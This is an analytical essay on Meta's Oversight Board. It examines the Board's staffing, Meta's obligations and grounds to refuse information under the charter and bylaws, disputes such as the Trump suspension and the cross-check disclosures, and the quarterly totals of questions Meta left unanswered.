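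Contractors are better for work that requires a wide range of expertise. The Board might need an Amharic specialist one month and a Khmer specialist the next, and employing both all year would be wasteful. Outside firms can also help in a sudden crisis, and it is easier to stop buying research than to lay people off. Because Meta extends the Board's funding a year at a time, that flexibility matters more than it would for an endowed institution.

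It is less clear whether employees or outside firms give more independent advice. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the Board since its creation, told Platformer that members' pay makes them less willing to push back against Meta. If so, employees could feel more pressure, because they have no other job to fall back on, though they don't vote on cases. A research firm depends less on the Board for its income, but it may want technology companies as clients. Conflict-of-interest rules can reduce that risk if the Board asks firms about their other clients.

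The Board's mix of a permanent core staff and outside specialists suits work that is partly repetitive and partly unpredictable. If the Board has to make further cuts, experienced case managers would be the hardest to replace, because they have spent years learning how Meta answers questions and a new hire would have to learn this from the files. By contrast, the Board can drop a translation contract and buy the same service again once it has the money.

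## What Meta must hand over and when it may refuse

The charter commits Meta in general terms to providing the board with information. Article 2, section 2.2.2 of the bylaws gives the details and lets Meta judge when it may decline a request.

### The promise in the charter

The February 2023 text of the Oversight Board's charter gives the Board five powers over cases, including the power to request information "reasonably required for board deliberations in a timely and transparent manner". Under two later articles, Meta "will provide" the information the Board reasonably requires to make a decision. Neither the charter nor the bylaws define "reasonably required".

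The charter also limits the promise by requiring Meta to respect legal and privacy restrictions when it provides information. A more general clause commits Meta to support the Board only where requests are technically and operationally feasible and "consistent with a reasonable allocation of Meta's resources". Meta could use that clause to refuse a question that would take its engineers too long to answer.

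The Board has no powers beyond those in the charter. It can ask Meta for information, but it can't search the company's files, inspect its software or question its engineers unless Meta agrees.

### What Meta must supply and what it may supply

The Oversight Board's June 2025 bylaws separate the facts Meta must provide from those it may provide on request, and list the grounds for declining.

| Meta's position | Information | When |
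|---|---|---|
| Must supply | The post; where it appeared; relevant basic information about the person who posted or reported it; the case history; the rule Meta applied and its reasons | Every selected case, including expedited ones |
| May supply | The post's reach and engagement; information about reports; case history, including enforcement actions; information about Meta's decision and policies; similar posts | When the Board asks |
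| May decline | Any request beyond the mandatory facts | When Meta determines that a ground for refusal applies |

Meta must hand over only limited facts. *A Privacy-Protected Way to Refer Cases to the Oversight Board* (Johnson, 2020) gives a user's name, profile photo and account creation date as examples of the basic information that Board members would see.

These facts don't cover Meta's wider enforcement, and the optional list doesn't clearly cover it either, because most of its items concern the post under review. A question about error rates across Facebook has to come under "information regarding Meta's decision and policies", which could be read to include almost anything or very little. Case history appears in both lists, so if Meta withheld part of an enforcement record, the Board and Meta could disagree about whether Meta was allowed to.

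The word "may" in the bylaws causes a bigger problem. The Oversight Board's trust agreement defines "may", for that agreement, as permission to act without an obligation. If it means the same in the bylaws, Meta could ignore a request without relying on any ground, and the list of grounds would have no purpose. A more natural reading is that Meta must answer unless a ground applies. The charter's "will provide" supports this reading, and the charter prevails over the bylaws where the two conflict.

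The wording is firmer for policy advisory opinions. Meta "will provide" the additional context or policy information the Board needs, and the bylaws list no grounds for refusal in these cases. This is probably because Meta itself asks for these opinions and has little reason to withhold facts from the Board.

### The grounds for refusal

Meta may decline a question if it determines that the Board doesn't reasonably need the answer for "decision-making in accordance with the intent of the charter". For example, if a panel reviewing an insulting cartoon asked how much Meta earns from advertising on political pages, Meta could fairly reply that this revenue has no bearing on whether the cartoon breaks its rules.

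Now suppose the panel asked how often Meta's software wrongly removes satire. The answer wouldn't decide what happens to the cartoon, but the Board would need it to recommend a change to the software. The bylaws commit Meta to providing information for decisions and policy advisory opinions but don't mention recommendations, so Meta could argue that it need not answer. The Board has a good reply, because the charter says a final decision may include recommendations. Still, a panel can struggle to show that it needs a document it has never seen.

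Meta can also decline a request if providing the answer is not technically feasible. For example, if the Board asked how many Amharic posts moderators had wrongly removed in the past year, and Meta had never recorded errors by language, it would have no figure to give. But Meta chooses what its systems record, so if it doesn't measure its mistakes, it can truthfully say that it can't report them. The Board would also struggle to tell whether a request was impossible to fulfill or just expensive.

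The narrowest ground for refusal is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. For example, Meta could withhold its lawyers' memo on whether leaving a post up would break German law. Privilege generally doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the Board could still ask whether the German government had demanded the post's removal.

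The last ground is the broadest. Meta may decline if it "cannot or should not" provide information because of legal, privacy, safety or data protection "restrictions or concerns". Some invented examples show the range:

- Legal: a court order forbids Meta to disclose a police request.
- Privacy: the panel asks for private messages between the person who reported a post and a friend.
- Safety: the answer would identify moderators in a country where an armed group has threatened them.
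- Data protection: the law bars Meta from sending certain users' personal data abroad.

Few people would object to a refusal in these cases, but the text also covers much weaker ones. An outside lawyer could check whether a legal restriction exists, but Meta alone decides whether it has a "concern". The charter's information article refers only to legal and privacy restrictions, so the bylaws give Meta more room to refuse than the charter appears to allow.

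Commercial secrecy and embarrassment are not among the listed grounds for refusal. The charter forbids members to disclose Meta's proprietary information publicly unless Meta and the Board have agreed, which suggests that its drafters expected Meta to share some with the Board. To keep a trade secret from a panel, Meta would have to rely on another ground, such as claiming that the panel didn't need it.

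### Who decides, and how quickly

Section 2.2.2 lets Meta decide for itself whether a ground for refusal applies ("where Meta determines"). The bylaws provide no appeal against that decision, no deadline for an answer and no penalty for an unjustified refusal. They also don't require Meta to name the ground it is using.

Meta has to explain itself more fully when it rules out a whole case than when it declines a question. If it decides that a case is legally ineligible for review, it must promptly tell the Board, identify the criterion and give its reasoning. A similar rule for declined questions would take Meta little effort, and would let the Board challenge a weak reason or rephrase a question to avoid a real privacy problem.

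The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) partly fills the gap on timing. The secretariat sends the panel's questions to Meta and sets a deadline. Panelists can ask for more at a preliminary meeting or during deliberations. But the rulebook "is not legally binding", and it attaches no consequence to a missed deadline, although a late answer leaves the Board less time to decide the case.

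If Meta refuses, the panel can ask again, look for the information elsewhere or decide without it. It can also report the refusal in its published decision, so Meta risks some bad publicity. The charter and bylaws don't specify whether a panel may count a refusal against Meta when weighing the evidence.

Going to court is an unpromising option for members because the code of conduct makes taking part in litigation against Meta a ground for disqualification. Meta's service contract with the LLC might contain enforceable promises about information, but the Oversight Board doesn't include it among the governing documents on its website.

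When Meta objects to a question from the Board, Meta also decides whether the objection is valid. A company that receives a subpoena for documents can object on some of the same grounds, including privilege, but a judge can rule on the objection and punish the company if it still refuses.

Meta has stronger rights to information from the trust than the Board has to information from Meta. Under the Oversight Board's trust agreement, the corporate trustee must supply whatever information about the trust Meta determines it needs to meet its regulatory requirements, including financial statements by the third day of every month. If Meta reasonably suspects fraud by a trustee or within the LLC, it can investigate, and the trustees must "fully cooperate". Meta has a good reason for these terms, since a listed company must publish accurate accounts. But they also show that the parties could agree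 to a firm deadline and a duty to cooperate when they wanted to.

There is a reasonable case for giving Meta the first say on refusals, because it knows which laws apply to its data and would face the consequences of breaking them. Users who report a post for harassment also haven't agreed to let 20 outside experts read their messages. These reasons justify letting Meta object, but they don't explain why nobody else can review the objection. A retired judge bound by confidentiality could examine disputed material without showing it to the panel.

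### Staff, data and software

Meta must assign employees to its dealings with the Board, partly to make sure that "the board's questions are answered". But the legal specialists among them also review cases for legal risk and protect users' data, so they might advise against answering. Meta must also provide staff to tell the Board about product and engineering developments. This could help a panel that doesn't know what to ask, but the bylaws don't specify how much Meta must tell it or when.

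The Board must handle the data it receives from Meta as Meta instructs and use them "only" to consider a case. Read strictly, this would stop the secretariat from combining figures from ten cases to study a pattern in Meta's enforcement. The section's title refers to confidentiality, privacy and data security, so its drafters may have had only personal data in mind, but the wording isn't limited to personal data.

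The Oversight Board's *Operational Privacy Notice* (2024) describes the Board as a data processor that reviews content "solely on behalf of Meta". In data protection law, a processor handles personal data for another organization and follows its instructions. This gives users some protection, because the Board can't use their information for its own purposes. It also makes the Board legally a service provider to the company it oversees, at least when it handles personal data. The Oversight Board's *Data Policy* (2026) likewise describes Meta as using the information in appeals to enable the Board to consider them.

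Members and staff must keep all case information, deliberations and the Board's operations confidential, as well as personal data. The LLC can also require members to sign agreements directly with Meta on confidentiality and data protection, and a breach can end their service. A member who thinks Meta's answer was misleading therefore can't simply publish it. These rules may also explain why the Board described reports of exposed personal details in its passport decision without giving the number of reports, though the Board hasn't said so.

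The public documents don't state who legally owns the case management tool, the Meta-built software in which members read the files. According to Johnson, members can also take notes, deliberate, vote and write decisions in the tool. She said a small group of Facebook employees who support the Board's work can review information in it, but not whether they could see members' notes or votes. The tool shows members only what Meta considers relevant to the Board's operations, so they can't browse Meta's records for anything it left out. Before deliberations, the secretariat has to check that the file contains everything the panel requested.

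### Who can change the rules

The information rules, like the funding rules, are in Article 2 of the bylaws, which Meta can amend if the trustees consent. The Board cannot amend that article itself, even to add a deadline. This differs from what Harris wrote in 2019, that "ultimately the board alone" would be able to change the bylaws.

Two-thirds of the Board's members must agree to any amendment to Article 2 that would remove an authority the Board already has. This is an important protection, but the bylaws leave unclear how far it covers the right to information. If Meta wanted to add trade secrets to the grounds for refusal, the Board could argue that the change reduced its authority, while Meta could reply that members remained free to ask whatever they liked. The bylaws also forbid anyone whose consent is necessary from withholding it unreasonably.

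A panel's right to request information also appears in Article 1, among the case-review rules that the Board can change only with Meta's consent. Lawfare's collection of Board documents records two rounds of smaller amendments to the bylaws in 2021, mostly to give the Board more time to select and decide cases.

The charter is harder for Meta to change, because an amendment needs the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the Board. No amendment to the bylaws may contradict the charter. Its promise of information is therefore more secure but less specific than the rules in section 2.2.2.

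The Board seems to have full control only over the rulebook, because its co-chairs and members set the procedures there. They could add a standard deadline for Meta's answers and a form on which Meta states its ground for each refusal. Meta would have no legal duty to fill in the form, but the Board could publish any that Meta left blank.

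## Three disputes over what Meta told the Board

The Board's right to information depends on Meta's cooperation, and Meta has not always cooperated. When the Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, Facebook refused to answer seven questions. In the same case it gave an incomplete account of cross-check, its separate review system for prominent users, and it later described the system misleadingly. In January 2025 Meta changed some of its most important rules without consulting the Board, whose members were still deciding cases under the old ones.

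### The suspension of Donald Trump

On January 6, 2021, while rioters were inside the US Capitol, Trump posted a video that told them to go home but added, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video 80 minutes later. It removed a second post, which referred to "great patriots", within eight minutes and blocked Trump from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely.

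Two weeks later Facebook referred the case to the Board, asking whether the indefinite suspension had been correct and requesting advice on suspending political leaders in general.

According to the Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021), the Board asked Facebook 46 questions. The company answered 37 in full and two in part, and declined to answer seven.

Some of the answers were valuable. Facebook disclosed that its reviewers or software had marked 20 of Trump's posts as breaking the rules before the company decided they did not. It had removed five others before January 6, but it reported only one strike (a recorded violation that can lead to a penalty) and didn't explain why the other removals had produced none. It also told the Board that it had never left up a rule-breaking post by Trump for being newsworthy.

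The decision gives the subjects of the unanswered questions but not their wording:

- how the news feed and other features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts;
- whether Facebook had studied, or planned to study, those design choices in relation to January 6;
- rule-breaking content from people who followed Trump's accounts;
- the suspension of other political figures and the removal of other content;
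- whether political officeholders or their staff had contacted Facebook about the suspension;
- whether suspending or deleting an account affects advertisers' ability to target its followers.

Facebook cited every ground for refusal in the bylaws, from irrelevance to attorney-client privilege. But the decision lists them with "and/or" and doesn't match them to questions, so readers can't tell whether Facebook considered its contacts with officeholders privileged, private or irrelevant. They also can't tell which two subjects it partly addressed.

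### Which refusals mattered to the ruling

The Board singled out the questions about platform design. Under the human rights test it applies, a restriction on speech must be the least intrusive way to achieve a legitimate aim. If Facebook could have limited the spread of Trump's election claims in November and December, it might never have needed to suspend his accounts. Only Facebook knew how far its systems had amplified the claims. The Board wrote that Facebook's refusal to answer made it difficult to judge whether milder measures, taken earlier, would have been enough.

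Even so, the answers would probably not have changed the ruling. The Board had to decide whether Facebook was right to act on January 6 and 7, when the violence was under way or had only just ended. Evidence that Facebook should have acted sooner would have made the company look worse, but it wouldn't have made the suspension less necessary that evening. The Board upheld the restrictions but rejected the indefinite penalty, because it could see from Facebook's rules that they didn't provide for one.

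The question about other political figures was closer to what the Board had to decide. When it rejected the penalty, the Board noted that Facebook had provided no information about any earlier indefinite suspension. A list of comparable cases would have shown whether Facebook was treating Trump differently from other leaders. It would also have helped the Board give the advice Facebook had requested, so a refusal on grounds of relevance is hard to defend here. Privacy is a better reason for withholding details of individual accounts, but Facebook could have removed the names.

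Data on followers' posts might have strengthened the Board's finding that Trump's words created a risk of violence. The Board relied instead on public evidence, such as a riot participant's statement, quoted in *The Washington Post*, that "I thought I was following my president." Information about contacts with officeholders could have shown whether politicians had influenced the penalty, though it had no bearing on whether the posts broke a rule. The Board was already worried that secrecy about the treatment of prominent accounts made people suspect political or commercial influence. The advertising question seems the least important to the case, and Facebook had a fair argument for declining to answer it.

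Facebook could argue that it had referred a decision about one man's accounts, not the design of the news feed. Answering questions about internal research on an attack that prosecutors were investigating also carried an obvious legal risk. But the Board could not test either argument. Good Authority, a political science site, pointed out that this exchange with the main party to a case was quite different from how a court operates.

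The Board didn't treat the refusals as evidence against Facebook. It recommended that the company comprehensively review how it may have contributed to the election-fraud narrative and to the tensions behind the riot, and communicate openly about the results. The review would, in effect, cover what Facebook had declined to discuss with the Board.

The binding part of the decision gave Facebook six months to replace the indefinite suspension with a defined penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension, after which it would assess whether the risk to public safety had receded. In January 2023 Meta decided that the risk had receded. The company had briefed the Board's leaders on its process earlier that month and told them the result one day before announcing it. The Board stressed that Meta alone had made the decision, and asked for more details of the risk assessment to check how Meta had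 carried out the ruling.

### What Facebook said about cross-check

Facebook's answer to one of the Board's questions eventually caused more trouble than any of its refusals to answer. The Board had asked whether Trump's page or account had gone through ordinary content moderation. Facebook replied that it had a system called cross-check, meant to reduce mistaken penalties against certain prominent accounts. If its systems found that a post from one of these accounts broke the rules, Facebook sent the post for additional internal review before deciding.

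Facebook had not mentioned cross-check when it referred the case or in the first set of case materials. This was a serious omission because Facebook had asked for advice on political leaders, and the Board later came to believe that cross-check covered many of them. The Board learned about cross-check only because someone had asked a broad question about how Facebook had treated the account.

Facebook's answer contained little new information. The company linked to an article it had published in 2018, after an earlier leak about the system. It also assured the Board that cross-check didn't exempt any account from its rules and that it had never had a general rule that was more permissive for political leaders.

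The Board was uneasy about cross-check. In its May 2021 decision, it recommended that Facebook explain how it chose accounts for the system and publish error rates for cross-check alongside those for ordinary moderation.

Facebook replied in June that it was "implementing fully" the first recommendation. It pointed to a new page in its Transparency Center, which described cross-check as a system for "high-visibility content" and gave no real criteria for including an account. Facebook rejected the second recommendation, saying its measurement systems were not designed to cover the "small number of decisions" made through cross-check.

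Just Security, a law and policy site, said this made little sense, because if the number was small, Facebook could have counted the reviews and reported how often they reversed the original finding. The Oversight Board's first reaction to Facebook's response as a whole was friendlier. It said it was "encouraged" that the company was adopting many of the Board's recommendations.

### The disclosures of September 2021

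Three months later, *The Wall Street Journal* published internal documents supplied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. According to the newspaper, cross-check covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, and a 2019 internal review found that up to 90% of reports about influential accounts went unexamined. Some prominent users had 24 hours to delete or edit a rule-breaking post to avoid a penalty. Some of the company's employees had called the practice of exempting accounts "not publicly defensible".

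Haugen said the company had repeatedly lied to the Board about cross-check during the Trump case. On September 21 the Board publicly called on Facebook to be open about the system, and Facebook briefed Board members the next day. In its *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, published on October 21, the Board said the Facebook team responsible for supplying it with information had "not been fully forthcoming" and that leaving cross-check out of the referral was "not acceptable". The reports also describe the briefing in detail.

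Facebook's public reply was mild. A spokesperson told Euronews (2021) that the Board's work had been "impactful", which was why the company had asked for its input on cross-check. Facebook had explained itself more fully in the briefing:

- On the "small number of decisions", it admitted that it should not have used the phrase. The number seemed small to teams that handle millions of decisions a day, but Facebook recognized that the wording could come across as misleading. It put the average number of cross-check reviews at under 10,000 a day.
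- On the 90% figure, it said the newspaper's numbers came from analyses of anecdotal cases that fell short of its usual standards for publication. At the time of the briefing, it said, cross-check reviewers examined 84% of the content from these accounts that someone had initially reported as violating.
- On "whitelisting", which it defined as exempting certain accounts from enforcement of its rules, it denied the practice.

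Even the upper limit of 10,000 reviews a day would be only about 0.01% of the 100 million enforcement attempts Meta was making daily when the Board later studied the system. Facebook's phrase was therefore defensible as a description of the proportion, but it gave outsiders the wrong idea of the size of a program that reportedly covered at least 5.8 million users.

The Board did not accuse Facebook of lying, and the evidence for a deliberate lie in the Trump case is weak. Facebook's answer matched what it had published in 2018, and the Board conceded that it had never directly asked how large the program was. The phrase about a small number came a month after the ruling, so it can't have influenced the Board's decision.

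The answer in the Trump case was still misleading because of what it left out. Some flagged posts never received the additional review that Facebook described and stayed up, though a panelist would naturally have assumed that every flagged post received one. Even by Facebook's own 84% figure, reviewers missed about one in six. The Board called this a good example of how less than forthcoming answers had deprived it of critical information.

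Unlike a refusal, an incomplete answer leaves a panel unaware that it lacks something, so it has no reason to ask again. In this case, the Board published a decision that relied on Facebook's description, and it learned what was missing only because an employee had taken documents to the press.

The Oversight Board did win some concessions. Facebook agreed to share the cross-check documents the newspaper had reported on. It also promised to provide, from then on, information about the wider context that might be relevant to the Board's cases. The Board committed to reporting on whether Facebook kept this promise.

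### The cross-check opinion of December 2022

Facebook also asked the Board for a policy advisory opinion on cross-check. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, Clegg (2021) wrote that the company was "proactively asking" for the Board's input. The request came a week after the Board publicly demanded transparency. The Board later said the advisory opinion came about because Meta had failed to disclose key information during the Trump case.

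The inquiry took more than a year. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* records that Meta answered 58 of 74 questions fully, 11 partially and five not at all. Meta took months to respond to some of them. It had itself asked for help on this subject, and the bylaws list no grounds for refusing information for an advisory opinion.

The main dispute was over the list of accounts guaranteed extra review. The Board asked for it repeatedly, because it could not judge whether cross-check protected the right people without knowing who was on the list. Meta replied that naming these users would breach its legal obligations on privacy. After taking legal advice, the Board told Meta that the company could have reduced the privacy problem and disclosed much more.

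Almost five months after the first request, Meta supplied a list without names. For each entry it gave the type of account, the country and language the user had selected, and whether Meta considered the account "civic" or a business "partner". But a quarter of the Instagram accounts had no country or language selected and belonged to neither category, so the Board learned only that they existed.

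The categories were also too broad. "Civic" covered government bodies, elected officials, candidates and "civic influencers", so the Board couldn't tell whether journalists and dissidents in a given country had the same protection as the officials they criticized.

Meta's concern was partly valid, because a leak showing that it gave a dissident special protection could endanger that person. But that risk doesn't apply to a government ministry's official page. Meta could have named public bodies and withheld the names of private individuals, which would have let the Board see which governments benefited.

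The Board also asked whether prominent users received lighter penalties than everyone else. Meta said it had no statistically significant data and had not located any research on the subject. The Board was troubled that Meta had either chosen not to track this or failed to disclose it, and it could not tell which. If a company is not measuring something, an overseer can ask it to start, but if the company is hiding the results, the overseer needs someone to search the company's files.

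The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent, and users viewed it 56 million times before Facebook removed it. Meta blamed a backlog for the delay. The Board asked how Meta had penalized Neymar, and Meta eventually disclosed that it had only removed the content, although it would normally have disabled the account.

The opinion also revealed a practice that Facebook's 2021 briefing had not made clear. Meta told the Board that, outside cross-check, it was applying about a thousand automatic exceptions a day, called "technical corrections", each of which blocked a specific penalty for a specific account. It acknowledged that different teams had added exceptions to the same account without coordinating, which had unintentionally shielded some accounts from many enforcement actions. Meta could still argue that its earlier denial of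 whitelisting was literally true, because each exception covered one type of violation and left the account subject to every other rule.

| When | What the company told the Board | What the Board learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021, Trump case | Some "high profile" accounts receive additional review | The press reported at least 5.8 million users; some flagged posts received no review |
| June 2021, reply to recommendations | Cross-check involves a "small number of decisions" | An average of under 10,000 reviews a day, for a program reported to cover millions of users |
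| September 2021, briefing | Facebook does not exempt accounts from enforcement | About 1,000 automatic exceptions a day, each for one account and one type of violation |

Despite the gaps, the Board learned enough from the 58 full answers to write a severe report. Meta disclosed that it took more than five days on average to reach a final decision on posts from listed accounts, and about 12 days in the United States. One post had been waiting for 222 days. People in the United States and Canada made up 9% of Facebook's monthly users but posted 42% of the content that went through this review. The Board concluded that Meta had built cross-check mainly to satisfy business concerns, although the company presented it as a protection for human rights.

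Meta maintained that it had created cross-check to prevent wrongful removals, for example of posts by journalists in war zones. In March 2023 it agreed to implement 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations fully and 15 partially, refused five and was still assessing one. Clegg said the changes would include regular public reporting on cross-check, which was close to what the Board had asked for in the Trump decision almost two years earlier.

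The Board also found that in mid-2022, users could not appeal to it about roughly a third of the content in cross-check. Its ordinary cases would therefore not have brought these posts to its attention, however good its questions were.

### The policy changes of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Its automated systems would focus on serious violations, and Meta would generally wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones. Meta had not consulted the Board about any of these changes.

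Kaplan said Meta had been removing too much content, and estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. The Board had criticized wrongful removals in many of its decisions, so it might well have supported parts of the plan. Its first public statement welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. But Kaplan's explanation did not cover why Meta had left the Board out of the changes.

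Meta had no formal duty to involve the Board. Meta can change its rules without asking for a policy advisory opinion, and an unfavorable opinion would not have stopped the changes.

The more immediate problem was the Board's pending cases, some of which concerned subjects on which Meta had changed its rules. These included two videos about transgender people in the United States and several posts supporting anti-immigrant riots in Britain. The panels had prepared these cases under the old rules and now needed to know how Meta would treat similar posts under the new ones, and what would happen to harmful content that its software no longer looked for. The Board delayed the cases to ask Meta new questions.

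The Board published the decisions in April 2025. In the American cases, a majority agreed with Meta that the videos should stay up. But the Board criticized Meta for announcing the January changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and without saying publicly whether it had first assessed their effect on human rights. It recommended that Meta examine the risks to LGBT people and report to the Board every six months.

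Meta may have told the Board more in confidence, so the lack of public information doesn't prove that Meta had made no assessment. The new questions let the Board consider the changes in its rulings, but they came too late for members to point out problems while Meta was drafting the rules.

Whether Meta kept its 2021 promise to share the wider context of cases is also debatable. A forthcoming change to the hate speech rules is surely relevant to a panel interpreting those rules. Meta could reply that a panel should judge a post by the rules in force, and that the company couldn't risk a leak of an unannounced policy. But Board members already work under strict confidentiality, and Meta could have asked the affected panels to wait without telling them exactly why.

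Skillful drafting of questions could not have solved this problem, because the members didn't know there was anything to ask about. The Trump case suggests a partial remedy, because a general question about whether Facebook had treated the account normally revealed cross-check. In every case the Board could ask whether Meta knows of any special procedure, internal research or planned rule change that bears on the post. Meta could still decline to answer, but the refusal would be a warning, and a false "no" would be a clear misstatement if the truth came out. Without such a question, the Board's records of which questions Meta answered and declined don't show what Meta failed to tell it.

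## Counting the questions Meta declined to answer

For about two years the Board published totals of how many of its questions Meta had answered in full, in part or not at all. Of the 725 questions counted, Meta answered 629 in full and 64 in part, and left 32, or about one in 23, unanswered. That is a low rate of refusal, but a missing translation counts as much toward it as Facebook's failure to answer questions about its own research on the Capitol riot.

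### Nine quarters of totals

The first totals came out in October 2021. The Oversight Board had sent Facebook 156 questions about the 11 decisions it issued in the first half of that year. Facebook answered 130 in full and 12 in part, and declined to answer 14.

The Board then reported every quarter. Each total covers decisions published that quarter, so the Board may have asked the questions several months earlier.

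| Quarter of decision | Asked | Answered | Answered in part | Unanswered | Unanswered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2021 | 43 | 38 | 0 | 5 | 11.6% |
| Q2 2021 | 113 | 92 | 12 | 9 | 8.0% |
| Q3 2021 | 103 | 89 | 9 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Q4 2021 | 54 | 51 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Q1 2022 | 62 | 53 | 8 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Q2 2022 | 59 | 51 | 7 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Q3 2022 | 60 | 54 | 5 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Q4 2022 | 175 | 148 | 17 | 10 | 5.7% |
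| Q1 2023 | 56 | 53 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 725 | 629 | 64 | 32 | 4.4% |

The quarterly figures for 2021 add up to the totals in the Oversight Board's annual report for that year. The Board asked Meta 313 questions about 20 decisions, and Meta answered 270 fully, 24 partially and 19 not at all.

The quarterly totals for 2022 are harder to compare with those for 2021 because two of them include questions about policy advisory opinions as well as cases. In the first quarter, 26 of the 62 questions were about an opinion on sharing people's home addresses. For the fourth quarter, the Oversight Board's *Q4 2022 transparency report* gives 101 questions about five cases in one paragraph and 74 about the cross-check opinion in another, and combines them only in its table. Five of the quarter's ten unanswered questions were about cross-check, so a reader who took 101 as the total would miss them.

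The Board also began asking Meta more questions, going from about seven for each of its first six decisions to about 21 for each case decision in 2022.

### The Trump case and the other ten decisions

The 14 refusals in the first report are 9.0% of the 156 questions. In the Trump case, Meta refused to answer seven of 46 questions, or 15.2%. Both rates count refusals the same way, because the Board's table for the second quarter of 2021 lists the Trump case among that quarter's five decisions and gives the same figures as the decision itself.

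The Trump case therefore accounted for half of the refusals but less than a third of the questions. In the other ten decisions, Facebook declined seven of 110 questions, or 6.4%.

Trump's case had the most refusals in 2021 but not the highest rate, so the count alone doesn't show that Facebook was unusually secretive about him. In a case about Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, Meta left three of 19 questions unanswered, or 15.8%. In one of the Board's first cases, about a post on Muslims in Myanmar, it left two of four unanswered. That is about three times the rate in Trump's case, but it doesn't mean Meta was three times as secretive. Most cases involve so few questions that one refusal more or less can change the percentage a lot.

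### Refusals and missing data

The Oversight Board's first reports used the label "declined to answer". By its *Q3 transparency report* (2021), the Board had changed this to "did not answer", which is more accurate because Meta often said it had no answer to give.

The annual report for 2021 lists each question Meta didn't answer that year, along with Meta's reason. Twelve of the 19 questions came from cases other than Trump's. For five of those 12, Meta said the Board didn't need the information. Four of the five were about past violations by a user or group, and the other was about how many strikes lead to a restriction on an account.

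In six more, Meta said it lacked the information or couldn't produce it. The Board asked, for example, why moderators had read the Öcalan post as a call to support him and his party. Meta replied that it doesn't require moderators to write down their reasons. It also couldn't determine how many posts it had wrongly removed during the three years when it had lost track of an exception to its own rules.

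The remaining question was whether Meta's public policy team in South Africa included anyone from South Africa. This can't have been hard to find out, but Meta declined to answer, citing the bylaws.

The mix was similar in 2022. Leaving aside the cross-check opinion, Meta gave no answer to eight questions. Four were requests for data that it said it could not supply, or not in time:

- how often posts flagged under its privacy rule end up being removed under a different rule;
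- the data it uses to predict how many people will see a post, which, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2022 transparency report*, would have taken several teams at least six weeks to generate;
- how much content its software and its human reviewers each remove under the rule on dangerous organizations, which it couldn't verify before the deadline;
- the percentage of user reports from Sub-Saharan Africa that it closes without review.

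The other four look like plain refusals. Meta would not share its human rights assessment for India, citing security risks. In a case about a British drill music video, it withheld two sets of figures on law enforcement requests, as well as copies of the requests from London's Metropolitan Police.

A single category for all of these is convenient but unfair, because readers can't tell a company with poor records from one that is being secretive. The annual report did much better by printing the reason next to each question, but the Board said it was making no claim about whether Meta had good reason not to answer. Readers have to judge that themselves, usually without the case file.

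### Patterns in the counts

The Oversight Board said in October 2021 that it asks specific questions, and includes the details in its decisions, to give users and researchers as much information as possible about how the company works. Counting the answers and refusals across decisions can also reveal patterns that no single decision would show.

The clearest pattern is that Meta left a larger share of questions unanswered in cases involving its rule on dangerous individuals and organizations, which covers terrorists and hate groups. The Board noted that 13 of the 19 unanswered questions in 2021 came from cases in which Meta had removed content under this rule. The Board didn't compare this with the number of questions it had asked, but its tables show that Meta left 10.7% unanswered in the five cases involving the rule (13 of 121) and 3.1% in all other cases (6 of 192). Excluding the Trump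 case lowers the first figure to 8.0%.

Outside the Trump case, Meta said that the information was irrelevant, that it had no record of it or that it couldn't calculate it. It didn't cite the legal and safety problems that terrorism raises, though they are the obvious explanation. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but they would have justified asking Meta whether it keeps worse records under this rule than under others.

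For its two policy advisory opinions of 2022, the Board asked Meta 100 questions. Meta answered 77 in full, 17 in part and six not at all, whereas it fully answered 89% of the questions in that year's cases. Opinions deal with whole systems, and questions about systems are probably harder and more awkward to answer than questions about one post.

Publishing the totals also exposes the company to bad press when it declines to answer. In October 2021 the totals reached the press within a day. *Facebook's Oversight Board reprimands the company over lack of transparency* (Sharma, 2021), in the United Arab Emirates newspaper *The National*, gave the full breakdown of the 156 questions. But the story opened with cross-check, and the numbers came much further down. A refusal to answer 14 of 156 questions is less newsworthy than a company withholding information about special treatment for celebrities.

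Publishing a count of declined questions can even benefit the company. In the heading above its first totals, the Board said that Facebook was answering most of the Board's questions. A company that answers 19 questions out of 20 can cite that figure as proof of its openness, whatever the unanswered question was about.

### What the totals leave out

In the drill music case, Meta answered 23 of 26 questions, or 88%, which is close to its average. But the three it left unanswered were all about requests from law enforcement, and police influence on Meta was the main issue in the case. The Board went on to criticize Meta's relationships with governments as haphazard and opaque. A panel could mark the questions it considers essential before sending them, so readers could see how many of those Meta answered. Marking them afterwards would be less convincing, because the Board might be tempted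 to mark whichever questions Meta had refused to answer.

The totals also don't show whether an answer was true or complete. The Board presumably counted Facebook's misleading description of cross-check in the Trump case as a full answer, since it had no reason at the time to do otherwise. The Board could correct its totals when it learns that an answer was misleading, but it doesn't appear to have done so in later reports.

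Partial answers are a problem because they can range from nearly everything to nearly nothing. In a case about a post by a regional government office in Ethiopia during the war in Tigray, Meta answered 14 of 20 questions in full and six in part. The six partial answers concerned subjects as important as its approach to moderation in armed conflicts. Because Meta refused no questions, counting only refusals would make it look more forthcoming in this case than in the Trump case, but it answered 70% of the questions in full, compared with 80% in the Trump case.

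Late answers also count as answers. The Board received some answers late in its early cases, so it agreed with Meta to set deadlines according to the number of questions it asks, but delays continued. The Oversight Board's *Q3 2022 transparency report* records that a case about a cartoon of Colombian police took 128 days, partly because Meta needed more time to check its data and decide what was confidential. That case still looks excellent in the totals, with 24 full answers, two partial ones and no refusals.

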